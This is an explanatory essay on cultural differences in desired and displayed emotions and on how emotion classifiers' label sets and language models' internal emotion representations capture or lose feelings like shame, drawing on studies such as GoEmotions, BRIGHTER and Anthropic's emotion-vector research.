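Cultures also differ in which feelings people want to have, which psychologists call ideal affect. In 2006, Jeanne Tsai and two colleagues measured it with a questionnaire on which people rated how much they feel states such as "excited" and "calm" in a typical week and how much they would ideally like to feel them. The researchers expected European Americans to want excitement, because their culture encourages people to influence their surroundings and excitement helps people act. They expected East Asians to want calm, because their cultures encourage people to adjust to others.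 In the first study, European Americans wanted excitement more and calm less than East Asian Americans did. In the second, they differed from Hong Kong Chinese in the same way.

Only half of that result held up when *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled answers from 31,034 people in 124 datasets. European Americans still wanted excitement more than East Asians did, but they also wanted calm more.

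The table gives the size of some differences as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within the groups. The last column converts *d* into something easier to picture. If you picked one person at random from each group, how often would the person from the higher-scoring group want the feeling more? (The conversion assumes bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.)

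| Feeling wanted | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | *d* | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement and similar states | European Americans | East Asians | 0.32 | 59% |
| Calm and similar states | European Americans | East Asians | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dullness and similar states | East Asians | European Americans | 0.51 | 64% |
| Excitement and similar states | South Koreans | Japanese | 0.85 | 73% |

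The well-known difference over excitement is small, since an even split would be 50 per cent. A chatbot that used a user's background to guess whether to be lively or quiet would be wrong very often. The gap between South Korea and Japan is more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole.

Nobody much wanted to feel dull, and every group wanted pleasant states more than unpleasant ones, but East Asians minded the unpleasant ones less.

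The groups differed less in the feelings they reported actually having. For both excitement and calm, the gap between European Americans and East Asians was only 0.08. This supports Tsai's main claim that culture affects what people want to feel more than what they actually feel. Two users may therefore report the same mood but evaluate it differently.

The result for calm may have reversed because European Americans' wish for calm rose over the years of data collection, which Tsai and colleagues suggest may be due to stressful events or the spread of meditation. But the rise was small, about 0.009 points a year on a five-point scale, or 0.18 over two decades. People's stated preferences may also differ from how they respond to others. In games where players decided how much money to entrust to a partner, East Asians gave more to calm partners than to excited ones. European Americans gave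 equally to both, although they had said they valued calm more.

### What people show

A user may also hold back a feeling because display rules discourage showing it. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* describes an earlier study in which people who scored high on individualism generally expressed their emotions more than low scorers did, but suppressed sadness more. Display rules may therefore differ by emotion, so it is too simple to call a whole culture expressive or reserved. A person from an individualist background might freely tell a chatbot how angry they are at their boss but not mention that they are sad.

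According to the same article, research on suppression has concentrated on feelings such as anger, contempt and disgust and neglected shame, worry and guilt. That leaves little research on the feelings that the student who failed the exam needs help with. If the student's family doesn't speak of shame, the student may come no closer to mentioning it than writing "I cannot face my parents."

How pleasant a feeling is only partly explains how much a society approves of it. In the comparison of Hong Kong and the Netherlands, students said how appropriate, valued and approved each of the 23 positive emotions was in their society. More pleasant emotions tended to be more approved of in both places, but the link was stronger among the Dutch.

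Such differences may reflect personality rather than national culture. In *Are Cultural Differences in Emotion Regulation Mediated by Personality Traits?*, Matsumoto found that Americans and Japanese differed in how they managed their emotions, but that differences in individual personality accounted for the whole gap. Culture could still matter, because growing up in one may shape the personality that the questionnaires measure. But the finding means that a user's country is a poor substitute for information about the individual user.

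### Feelings that connect and feelings that set apart

Friendliness is pleasant and guilt is unpleasant, but psychologists call both engaging emotions because they connect a person to others. Pride, which is pleasant, and anger, which is unpleasant, are disengaging emotions because they assert a person's independence from others.

Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006) tested whether Japanese and Americans differ in how strongly they feel engaging and disengaging emotions. In one of their two studies, according to Penn State, participants recalled the most emotional episode of their day each evening for 14 days and rated how strongly they had felt 27 emotions during it. The Japanese reported feeling engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while the Americans tended to report the opposite. Daily reports of real episodes are better evidence than a single questionnaire about how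 people usually feel, but they still depend on what people are willing to say about themselves.

A later comparison, *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation*, complicates the contrast between East and West. It scored people on their tendency to feel engaging rather than disengaging emotions. The average was 1.38 in China, 0.63 in the United States and 0.19 in India. The Indian participants scored below the Americans, although India is often grouped with China as a collectivist country, one where people put the group first.

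Scores on this measure also varied more within each country than between the two. The Chinese and American averages differed by 0.75, while the standard deviation, the typical distance of individuals from their own group's average, was 1.15 in China and 1.02 in the United States. By the same conversion as in the table, a randomly chosen American would score higher than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about three times in ten.

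*Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, which compares Japan with Brazil, notes that Latin Americans tend to value excited states over calm ones because lively expression helps people build relationships there. Concern for relationships can therefore favour calm in one region and excitement in another. Researchers expect variety within Japan too, and *Voluntary settlement and its consequences on predictors of happiness* tests whether independent and interdependent ideas coexist on the northern island of Hokkaido.

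The feelings people want also vary by age, sex and class. In Tsai's pooled data, women wanted calm more than men did, and people who placed themselves lower on the income scale wanted it more than those who placed themselves higher. Older people wanted excitement less. A 50-year difference in age went with a drop of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, which is roughly as large, relative to the spread among individuals, as the gap between European Americans and East Asians.

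### What one label set would keep and lose

If a company wrote one list of emotions in English and used translations of it everywhere, the distinction between feeling good and feeling bad would mostly survive, and software that only needed to detect distress could be useful in many languages. Some groupings of emotions would also survive, because different language families group emotions in ways that overlap more than expected by chance.

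The borders between categories would be less reliable. If the list separates grief from regret, a Persian rater who reads *ænduh* in a message has to choose between them. The choice affects the reply, because a mourner needs condolence and a person with regrets may want help making amends. The rest of the message will often make clear which one the writer meant, but when it doesn't, the rater has to add a distinction that the writer did not make.

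A translated list also leaves out how people value a feeling. Two calm people would get the same label even if one is glad to be calm and the other wishes life were more exciting. The list also wouldn't record whether the feeling is proper to show. If it included shame, the chatbot could label the student's message correctly, but it would still have to find out whether an apology to the parents would mend things in that family or make them worse.

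## Where do the labels in emotion classifiers come from?

A developer building an emotion classifier for text needs a set of labels and thousands of texts that people have sorted with them. Borrowing both is easiest. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) found in *GoEmotions* that the vast majority of earlier text datasets used slight variations on Ekman's six emotions, scored texts for valence and arousal, or did both. Ekman took his six from Darwin, as Bonard and Cortal (2024) point out in *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, and tested them on photographs of faces. Researchers now use much the same list to label tweets and news headlines.

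The psychologist Robert Plutchik published the other common list in 1980. Its eight emotions are Ekman's six plus trust and anticipation, and neither list includes shame.

A text can convey a feeling by naming it ("I am happy today"), by displaying it ("Ah! That's great!") or by describing a situation that suggests it ("She gave me a gift"). Bonard and Cortal take this distinction from the linguist Raphaël Micheli, and argue that most labelling schemes have implicitly concentrated on feelings that the writer names. "I failed the exam. I cannot face my parents" suggests a feeling without naming it. A rater has to know what such a situation usually means to the person in it to label the feeling, so the choice of rater matters as well as the choice of emotion categories.

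### How Google's researchers arrived at 27 labels

Demszky and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted a longer list of emotions for uses such as chatbots and customer feedback. Joy is the only positive emotion in Ekman's six, so a classifier limited to those six cannot tell gratitude from amusement. Their co-author Alan Cowen also led the study of six million videos. In 2017 he and the psychologist Dacher Keltner had reported that short videos produce 27 distinct kinds of emotional experience. They collected many people's reactions to varied material and used statistics to find how many kinds of feeling the reactions separated into, instead of fixing the number in advance.

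The Google team started from Cowen and Keltner's emotion categories, made sure to include Ekman's six, and consulted Plutchik's work and a study of speech. It knew of no research that had identified the main emotions people recognise in text, so it assumed that those found in video and speech would also apply to text.

In two pilot rounds, raters labelled 3,000 and then another 2,000 Reddit comments, and could type in emotions that weren't on the list. The researchers considered 56 categories in all, according to *GoEmotions* (Alon and Ko, 2021), a blog post announcing the dataset's release. The team dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness because raters seldom chose them or couldn't agree on them. It added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse, which raters had suggested or the researchers had noticed in the comments. The final list had 27 emotions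 plus "neutral". Cowen and Keltner also have 27 emotions, but the lists differ, so the matching number is a coincidence.

These were sensible decisions for sorting Reddit comments, but they suit a chatbot less well. A classifier trained on the final list can't label a user as calm, a feeling that cultures value differently. The list also lacks Plutchik's category of trust.

The comments were posted between 2005 and January 2019 on Reddit, whose users lean young and male. The team filtered out offensive material and kept comments of 3 to 30 words or punctuation marks. It then trained a small classifier on 2,200 pilot examples, used it to predict the emotion in each remaining comment, and removed some of the comments with the most common emotions. This kept common emotions from greatly outnumbering rare ones, but it could only balance emotions that already had a label.

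### Eighty-two raters in India

The finished dataset contains 58,009 comments, labelled by 82 native English speakers from India. Three raters read each comment and could choose several emotions for it. They couldn't see who wrote it, which forum it came from or what it was replying to. If no two of them agreed on any label, two more people rated the comment.

At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 per cent of the comments. This is well above chance, but the extra raters made a match more likely. If each rater had picked one of the 28 labels at random, the same procedure would have produced a match on nearly a third of the comments. The team had also removed labels that raters disagreed about, and acknowledged that agreement was high partly because they had chosen labels that were easy to interpret.

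Three or more raters agreed on only 31 per cent of the comments. That figure slightly understates agreement, because a comment on which only two of the first three raters agreed never went to a fourth, who might have agreed with them.

Agreement between raters also varied widely by emotion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as the adjusted Rand index does, was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.39 for fear, 0.36 for remorse, 0.22 for embarrassment and 0.10 for grief. Grateful people tend to write "thanks", but few words are specific to grief, so raters have to infer it from a short comment without the surrounding conversation.

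Demszky and colleagues defended their choice of raters in a footnote, citing a 2019 study co-written by Cowen. It found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that study tested tone of voice. According to Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, the study held the words constant and found at least 12 emotional meanings that listeners in both countries distinguished. It had started with 30 categories. The raters of Reddit comments worked from text alone and had to interpret American slang, jokes and politics, which the study didn't cover.

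The team also tested whether its 27 labels were distinct. It randomly split each comment's ratings in half and looked for combinations of labels that varied together in both halves. All 27 of the resulting dimensions passed, so raters weren't using "annoyance" and "anger", for instance, interchangeably. But both halves came from the same pool of raters, so the test couldn't show whether the people who wrote the comments would have drawn the same distinctions.

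Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, criticised the dataset on this point. It showed its own workers 1,000 random comments with their labels and asked whether each label was reasonably accurate. The workers found strong errors in 308. Surge's examples include "hell yeah my brother", labelled as annoyance, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite.", labelled as love. Surge blamed the missing context and the original raters' unfamiliarity with American culture, and recommended its own American workforce.

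The examples are convincing, and a sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate a rate of about 30 per cent, but Surge is a vendor criticising a rival way of working. It doesn't report how often its workers agreed with one another, and two careful Americans might disagree about emotions such as grief and embarrassment nearly as often as the Indian raters did. Its workers also judged existing labels, which is a different task from choosing one out of 28. Surge didn't separate its two explanations, the raters' background and the missing context. An American might catch the sarcasm in the McDonald's comment more easily without context, but an Indian rater who saw the whole conversation might catch it too. Demszky and colleagues themselves listed the raters' background as a possible source of bias.

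### What an F1 score of .46 means

The researchers trained a classifier on the labels and tested it on comments it had not seen. They scored it with F1, which combines recall, the share of comments with a given label that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its predictions of that label that are correct.

For embarrassment, recall was .49 and precision .39. Suppose the test contained 100 comments that raters had labelled as embarrassed. The classifier would find 49 of them, but it would have to flag about 126 comments to do so, and 77 of those flags would be wrong. The formula is:

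F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For embarrassment this gives an F1 of 2 × .39 × .49 ÷ .88, or .43. A classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which leaves precision low, or by flagging only the most obvious cases, which leaves recall low.

The average score across all 28 labels was .46. Gratitude scored .86 and grief scored 0. Because the average weights every label equally, grief's 0 lowers it as much as a 0 for admiration would, even though admiration was 30 times more frequent.

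The classifier was built on BERT, an early language model far weaker than those behind today's chatbots, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. A better model would match the raters' labeling habits more closely, but it would still predict less reliably the labels they applied inconsistently. Where the raters misread a joke, it would score higher by repeating their mistake.

### Where the student's shame goes

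The 27 emotions include embarrassment and remorse but not shame. The team defined embarrassment for raters as "Self-consciousness, shame, or awkwardness". In the comments, "shame" was also one of the five words most strongly associated with that label. A rater who thought the student was ashamed would therefore probably choose embarrassment, the same label as for someone who tripped on stage. A light joke might help the person who tripped but hurt the student.

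Demszky and colleagues also grouped their 27 labels under Ekman's six emotions, which shrinks the distinction further. They put all the positive labels under joy and the ambiguous ones, such as curiosity and confusion, under surprise. They put disappointment, embarrassment, grief and remorse under sadness. The label on the student's message would change from shame to embarrassment to sadness.

Grouping the labels this way raised the average F1 from .46 to .64, partly because fewer mistakes counted as errors. For example, a classifier that mistakes embarrassment for grief is no longer marked wrong, because the shorter list puts both under sadness. A company that compared only the scores would choose the shorter list, even though it provides less detail about users' emotions.

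More information can be lost before training, because the researchers discarded any label that only one rater had chosen for a comment. If two raters read the student's message as sad and a third, perhaps the only one whose family treats a failed exam as a disgrace, chose embarrassment, the classifier would learn only "sadness" from that message.

Developers can add shame. Older collections contain it, including one by Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott, who gathered reports of emotional events from 3,000 people of varied cultural backgrounds. Its labels are anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame. Demszky and colleagues took a classifier trained on their own dataset and retrained it on small samples from Scherer and Wallbott's. With 100 or 200 new examples, it did better than a classifier trained on those examples alone. A team that notices shame is missing from the Google labels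 could therefore start with those labels and train its software to recognise shame with relatively few new examples.

### The same six labels in 28 languages

To avoid relying on distant raters, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers label texts in their own languages for *BRIGHTER*. The collection contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages from seven families, and many of these languages previously had few such resources. The researchers note that the labels record only perceived emotion.

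The labels were still anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, plus "neutral". The only exceptions are English, which leaves out disgust, and Afrikaans, which leaves out surprise, because their data had too few cases of those emotions. The instructions gave "I just passed my exams!" as an example of joy, but they had no obvious label for the shame of a student who failed. The lists of related words under each emotion include "dejected" and "apprehensive" but not "ashamed", and the instructions defined neutral texts as those that express none of the six emotions. A rater who recognised only shame in a message and followed the instructions exactly would have to label it neutral.

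During a trial run, the team told Algerian Arabic raters that a complex emotion missing from the list, such as bitterness or jealousy, might involve both anger and sadness. Raters could tick several boxes, so the advice was practical, but it assumes that jealousy is made up of anger and sadness. A classifier trained on the results could not distinguish a jealous message from one that is angry about one thing and sad about another.

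Raters also scored the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3. The researchers kept an emotion if at least two raters gave it 1 or more and the average of all the scores was above 0.5. For example, if five raters scored a text 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for sadness, the average would be 0.4 and the researchers would drop the emotion. If one of those raters gave it a 2 instead of a 1, the average would be 0.6 and they would keep it.

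The rule's effect depends on how many people rate a text. In Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, each text had three raters, so scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67 and pass. In Chinese, where each text had five raters, two scores of 1 and three of 0 average 0.4 and fail. Some English texts had 30 raters. If seven of them detected moderate sadness and the rest none, the average would be 14 ÷ 30, or 0.47, and the final label would omit sadness. A reading shared by a small group of people is therefore more likely to end up in the final label in languages with few raters per text, but those labels are also more likely to reflect one person's mistake. Muhammad and colleagues also published the individual ratings, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

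### Too little data or the wrong labels?

The researchers used the collection to test five large language models. They showed each model eight examples and asked whether a text expressed a given emotion, one emotion at a time. For some of the languages, the table gives the best score among the five models, as an average F1 multiplied by 100.

| Language | Source of the texts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
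| Hindi | Mostly written for the dataset | 79.7 |
| Latin American Spanish | Social media | 73.3 |
| English | Social media | 65.6 |
| Hausa | News and social media | 51.9 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News and social media | 40.4 |
| Yoruba | News | 27.4 |
| isiZulu | News and social media | 22.0 |
| Emakhuwa | News and social media | 20.4 |

Current models would probably do better, since the newest of the five dates from early 2025. The gaps between languages also partly reflect the texts. For Hindi, the team asked people to write emotional sentences on topics such as family and added a few hundred written by ChatGPT. Most of these texts carry a single emotion, and they are easier to judge than news headlines in Yoruba.

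Low scores like these could mean that the models haven't learned enough of the language or that the six labels don't fit its speakers. Comparing Mozambican Portuguese with Emakhuwa helps separate these explanations. Translators produced the Emakhuwa texts from the Portuguese ones, and the ratings for both languages have identical reliability scores, which suggests that the labels were copied from the Portuguese texts. The models were classifying nearly the same material with the same six labels, yet their best score was 40.4 in Portuguese and 20.4 in Emakhuwa. The most likely reason is that they had learned much less Emakhuwa.

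Training experiments with smaller language models support this. LaBSE, one of these models, scored 11.6 on Yoruba when trained on related languages without any Yoruba examples, and 32.6 after training on about 3,000 labelled Yoruba texts. In Igbo, another Nigerian language, the same change raised its score from 18.1 to 45.9. The labels hadn't changed, so the gains came from the added data. But LaBSE scored 64.2 in English with slightly fewer labelled examples than it had in Yoruba. The remaining gap could come from the model's earlier training text, the difficulty of headlines, or the labels.

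The models also tended to do better when the researchers wrote the instructions in English instead of the language of the text, especially for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. Algerian Arabic was an exception, where one model did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic. The overall pattern again suggests that the models had trouble with the languages, but it is weaker evidence because the instructions name the emotion. Switching to English replaces the Hausa word for anger with the English one, so the switch may have changed the concept as well as made the instructions clearer.

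These scores cannot show that the six labels suit Yoruba or Emakhuwa speakers, because the correct answers use the same six labels. To find feelings that have no label, researchers would have to let raters suggest their own words, as the Google team did in its pilot rounds. If raters in one language kept suggesting the same words as the team collected more data, that would be evidence of a gap in the list.

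### Labels in current voice products

The Google dataset is hard to trace into a particular chatbot. Alon and Ko named empathetic chatbots as a possible use, but the tutorial they released with the dataset trains a model to suggest emojis. BRIGHTER's role in evaluation is clearer. Its creators used it to test DeepSeek, Llama and other models in 2025, and they forbid commercial use without their approval.

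Cowen's approach has been more visible commercially. According to Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, he led Google's work on affective computing before founding the voice company Hume AI in 2021. The company openly criticises older label sets. Hume AI's *About* says scientists spent 50 years studying six emotions that cover only 30 per cent of what people experience, which it calls the "30% problem". This is a company's description of its competitors, but its own early list was longer. Hume AI's *Speech prosody* names 48 expressions for the voice, with shame, guilt and embarrassment as separate entries.

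Hume put those labels into conversations through its voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* explains that when a customer connected the assistant to an outside language model, the software transcribed what the user said, scored the tone of voice for each expression, and sent the model the transcript with the scores as text. The model wrote the reply and the assistant spoke it. If the student had said the exam message aloud, the model could have received a score for shame, which a six-label classifier cannot produce. Hume told developers that a score means observers would probably hear that emotion, though the speaker may not feel it.

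Hume has since announced that it plans to end access to the assistant on 13 November 2026, according to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*. It set 14 June 2026 as the last day to use its separate software that scored recordings for the 48 expressions. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind was hiring Cowen and several Hume engineers to work on voice and emotion.

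The company now sells expression measurement. Its current software has 413 expression names for speech, plus 190 descriptions of the voice such as "monotone", according to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*. It still has 48 expression names for faces. Customers can use the scores to guide a voice assistant's next reply, as Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* advertises, or to choose and label training data. The company also runs a benchmark of other firms' voice models, in which Google's came first with 3.76 and OpenAI's second with 3.74. Hume says the research approach Cowen developed defines its categories and shapes how it evaluates these models. The categories can therefore affect assistants that never run Hume's software, if their makers try to improve their benchmark scores.

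Someone still had to choose the 413 names, and no customer service team will write 413 kinds of reply. Hume AI's newest product, described in *Introducing the first audio-native decision model*, lets customers choose the labels. A company writes its own question, such as which emotion a caller is showing, and supplies the possible answers, and the model picks one. If the company offers only "happy", "sad" and "angry", the model will give an ashamed caller one of those three labels.

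## What emotion concepts does a language model learn from text?

A large language model can write to the student about shame without choosing from a list of labels. It learned its emotion concepts from its training text. Nobody chose them, so researchers can't look them up in a list and have to infer them from the model's answers or from the numbers inside it. Most of these studies start with emotion words the researchers chose, and those words affect the results.

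### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can treat the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to an emotion concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues reported finding such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

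The researchers started with 171 English emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics. For each pair of word and topic, they had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, speech, thoughts and circumstances. Without the ban, the vector for "ashamed" might have captured little more than the word itself.

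The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all emotions. Suppose each list of activations had only three numbers. If the ashamed stories averaged (5, 2, 1) and the stories for all emotions averaged (5, 1, 3), the difference would be (0, 1, −2). The first number was equally high for every emotion, perhaps because every text was a short story, so the subtraction removes it.

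Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, the researchers had a model write neutral dialogues, such as questions about programming or history, and found the main directions in which activations varied across them. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. For a direction *p* of length 1, this means replacing each emotion vector *v* with *v* − (*v* · *p*)*p*.

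The resulting vectors respond to situations as well as to words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol and wrote "I feel really great right now." When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still claimed to feel great. A classifier trained to label perceived emotion would probably return "joy" for both messages.

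Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. An active vector therefore does not measure what the user feels. It may reflect the danger the user is in, or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. The researchers also found separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other person in the conversation.

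To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations, a technique called steering. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for the words describing an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude would choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time 77 per cent of the time with the first vector and 15 per cent with the second. The researchers added the vectors at a high strength, half the typical size of the activations, so the effects may be weaker in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that the vectors can change what the model chooses, which a correlation alone could not show.

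### Valence, arousal and everything else

To see how the 171 vectors relate to one another, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining difference, and so on. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and separated serene and reflective feelings from angry and playful ones.

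The first two components look like valence and arousal. For 45 of the words, the researchers compared the components with ratings of valence (pleasure) and arousal that people had given in a 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian. The first component correlated at .81 with the valence ratings and the second at .66 with the arousal ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each pair has in common, about 66 per cent for valence and 44 per cent for arousal.

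The two components together leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained. Much of what distinguishes one emotion from another in the model must therefore lie outside valence and arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the pattern and expected much simpler programs to show it too. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this while repeating the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a freely downloadable Google model. Hollowell first calculated emotion vectors from the fixed numbers the model stores for each token, before any layer has taken the surrounding words into account. These vectors already had a correlation of .48 with human valence ratings, which rose to .72 about two-thirds of the way through the model. So part of the valence pattern comes from which words appear in happy and unhappy stories. The correlation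 for arousal started at only .18 and rose to .67, so the model has to compute arousal from context.

### The words and stories that went in

Sofroniew and colleagues report only that they "generated" their list of 171 words. It contains all but one ("glad") of the 28 words that Russell arranged in a circle in 1980. Any long list of emotions would include "happy" and "sad", but few people asked to name emotions would offer "droopy", "sleepy" or "at ease", which also appear on both lists. The newer list most likely draws on Russell's words, though the overlap alone can't show whether it does so directly or through later research that reused them.

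The model could have arranged the words in some other way, so the overlap did not force valence and arousal to emerge. But principal components depend on what varies within a list, and this one includes "sleepy", "sluggish", "energized" and "stimulated", which differ greatly in arousal. A list with more words for feelings that connect or separate people might have produced a strong social component, like the one that emerged when Japanese and Korean participants sorted emotion words.

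Hollowell's results depend heavily on which words are on the list. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with only the 45 words that have ratings from 1977, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. The full list also leans towards unpleasant feelings. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 words fell on the negative side, and a comparison with human ratings showed that this imbalance came from the choice of words rather than from the model.

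The method also returns one vector for every word it receives, whether or not the model represents that word as a separate concept. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of .987, where 1 means the same direction. So 171 vectors are not evidence of 171 emotion concepts. Researchers who start with fewer labels will get fewer vectors. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) takes eight emotion directions from 7,417 comments in Google's Reddit dataset, and those directions depend on how raters in India understood the comments.

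Anthropic's list is far more detailed than most label sets, with separate entries for "ashamed", "embarrassed", "humiliated" and "guilty". One of the 100 topics, "A student receives a much lower grade than expected", is close to the student's situation, and Claude wrote 12 stories on it about an ashamed character.

Many of the other topics assume a North American way of life. Someone receives an invitation to a high school reunion, finds a time capsule or learns that their apartment building is "going condo", meaning that the owner will sell the flats separately. In another, an adult child moves back in with their parents, which is notable only where children are expected to leave home. Some topics would make sense almost anywhere, such as two siblings inheriting their grandmother's house.

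Because every emotion shares the same topics, subtracting the average should remove most of the setting, so the "ashamed" vector won't point towards school reunions. But it can't remove how characters come to feel shame and how they show it in those settings. Suppose Claude's ashamed characters mostly avoid old classmates and criticise themselves, and seldom worry about disgracing their families. The vector would then represent the first kind of shame better than the student's.

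Claude wrote the stories, which suits a study of Claude's own concepts but doesn't show whether anyone else would recognise them. Anthropic's team checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions by hand. Hollowell did the same with a new set of stories by Claude and judged that 298 of the 300 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. This is reassuring about the stories' quality, but Hollowell was the only reader and works at an American university, so readers in Seoul or Lagos might have found more of the stories unclear.

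### Repeating the study in open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) applied a smaller version of the method to two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used the same 171 emotions but only nine stories for each. Each model wrote a set of stories, and the researchers tested both models on both sets.

Valence emerged clearly, with a highest correlation with human ratings of .76 in Apertus and .83 in Gemma. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models match human ratings, because they come from whichever layer gave the best result. Gemma's correlation with the stories by Apertus fell to nearly zero only a few layers after its peak.

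The correlation for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. With Gemma's stories, it reached .45 in Apertus and .41 in Gemma. With Apertus's stories, it was no higher than .21 in either model. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and include more bodily signs of arousal. A researcher could therefore conclude that arousal is fairly important in a model or that it hardly matters, depending only on which model wrote the test stories.

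Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated either, because it matched human ratings only with the full word list and in the later layers. Valence has held up much better. Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), compared six versions of Gemma 2 of different sizes, with and without post-training, and found that the correlation with human valence ratings stayed between .71 and .78. The stronger result for valence than for arousal matches the order of importance that Jackson and colleagues found in their word lists.

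The version of Gemma in Hollowell's first study had no post-training, so it must have acquired its emotion concepts by learning to predict text. Post-training can change how active the emotion vectors are, but it isn't needed to create them.

All these replications used Anthropic's list of English words. They are good evidence that the valence pattern isn't peculiar to Claude, but they can't show what a list from another language would have revealed.

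### Do the concepts carry over to other languages?

A vector found with English stories may well respond to Korean text. That would show that the model connects the text with an English concept, but it could not reveal a Korean concept that English lacks. To look for such a concept, researchers would need to start with Korean emotion words and with stories that Korean speakers recognise as good examples of them. They could apply the same arithmetic to those stories, so the limit comes from Anthropic's inputs rather than its method.

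Direct comparisons between languages have given mixed results. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian to extract vectors for emotion detection, and found that the vectors pointed in very similar directions. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also found a shared emotional space in eight datasets covering five languages.

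*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of .47 between the valence directions for English and Spanish, but only .16 between those for English and French. These figures may be unstable because the method used only nine emotion stories. The researchers also found that one model trained mainly on English did no better than chance with stories in other languages, while a small multilingual model did well. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that individual units responding to emotion in one language often don't respond to it in another.

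These findings can all be true, because a model could use much the same direction to detect emotion in five languages and still link shame to different situations in each. Similar directions are therefore weak evidence that the emotion concepts match across languages.

Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with English and Korean speakers. They asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate, from 0 to 100, the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotions (1,596 pairs in total), and put the same questions to both models in both languages. The English and Korean speakers' ratings had a correlation of .72, so the two groups agreed on a good deal but far from everything.

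The table shows how closely each model's ratings matched those of each group.

| Model and language of the question | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in English | .91 | .71 |
| GPT-4o, in Korean | .88 | .75 |
| Claude 3.5, in English | .93 | .72 |
| Claude 3.5, in Korean | .88 | .77 |

Both models matched English speakers more closely than they matched Korean speakers, whichever language the researchers used. Asking in Korean raised the match with Korean speakers by only .04 for GPT-4o and .05 for Claude. Even then, the models were only slightly closer to Korean speakers than English speakers were. A chatbot could therefore answer a Korean user in fluent Korean while relating feelings to one another much as an English speaker would.

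Noisier Korean data could produce a gap like this, since no model can closely match averages that contain a lot of random error. But each pair received about 16 ratings from English speakers and 14 from Korean speakers, which doesn't suggest a large difference in noise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both date from 2024, so current models may have narrowed the gap.

The English speakers rated guilt and shame as more similar than the Korean speakers did. If a chatbot follows the English pattern, it might treat a Korean student's shame about failing an exam as guilt and suggest an apology, although the student has wronged nobody. In English, "unhappiness" was close to despair and hopelessness, while in Korean it was close to anger and exasperation. A reply that consoles an unhappy Korean user for losing hope might therefore fail to address the user's anger.

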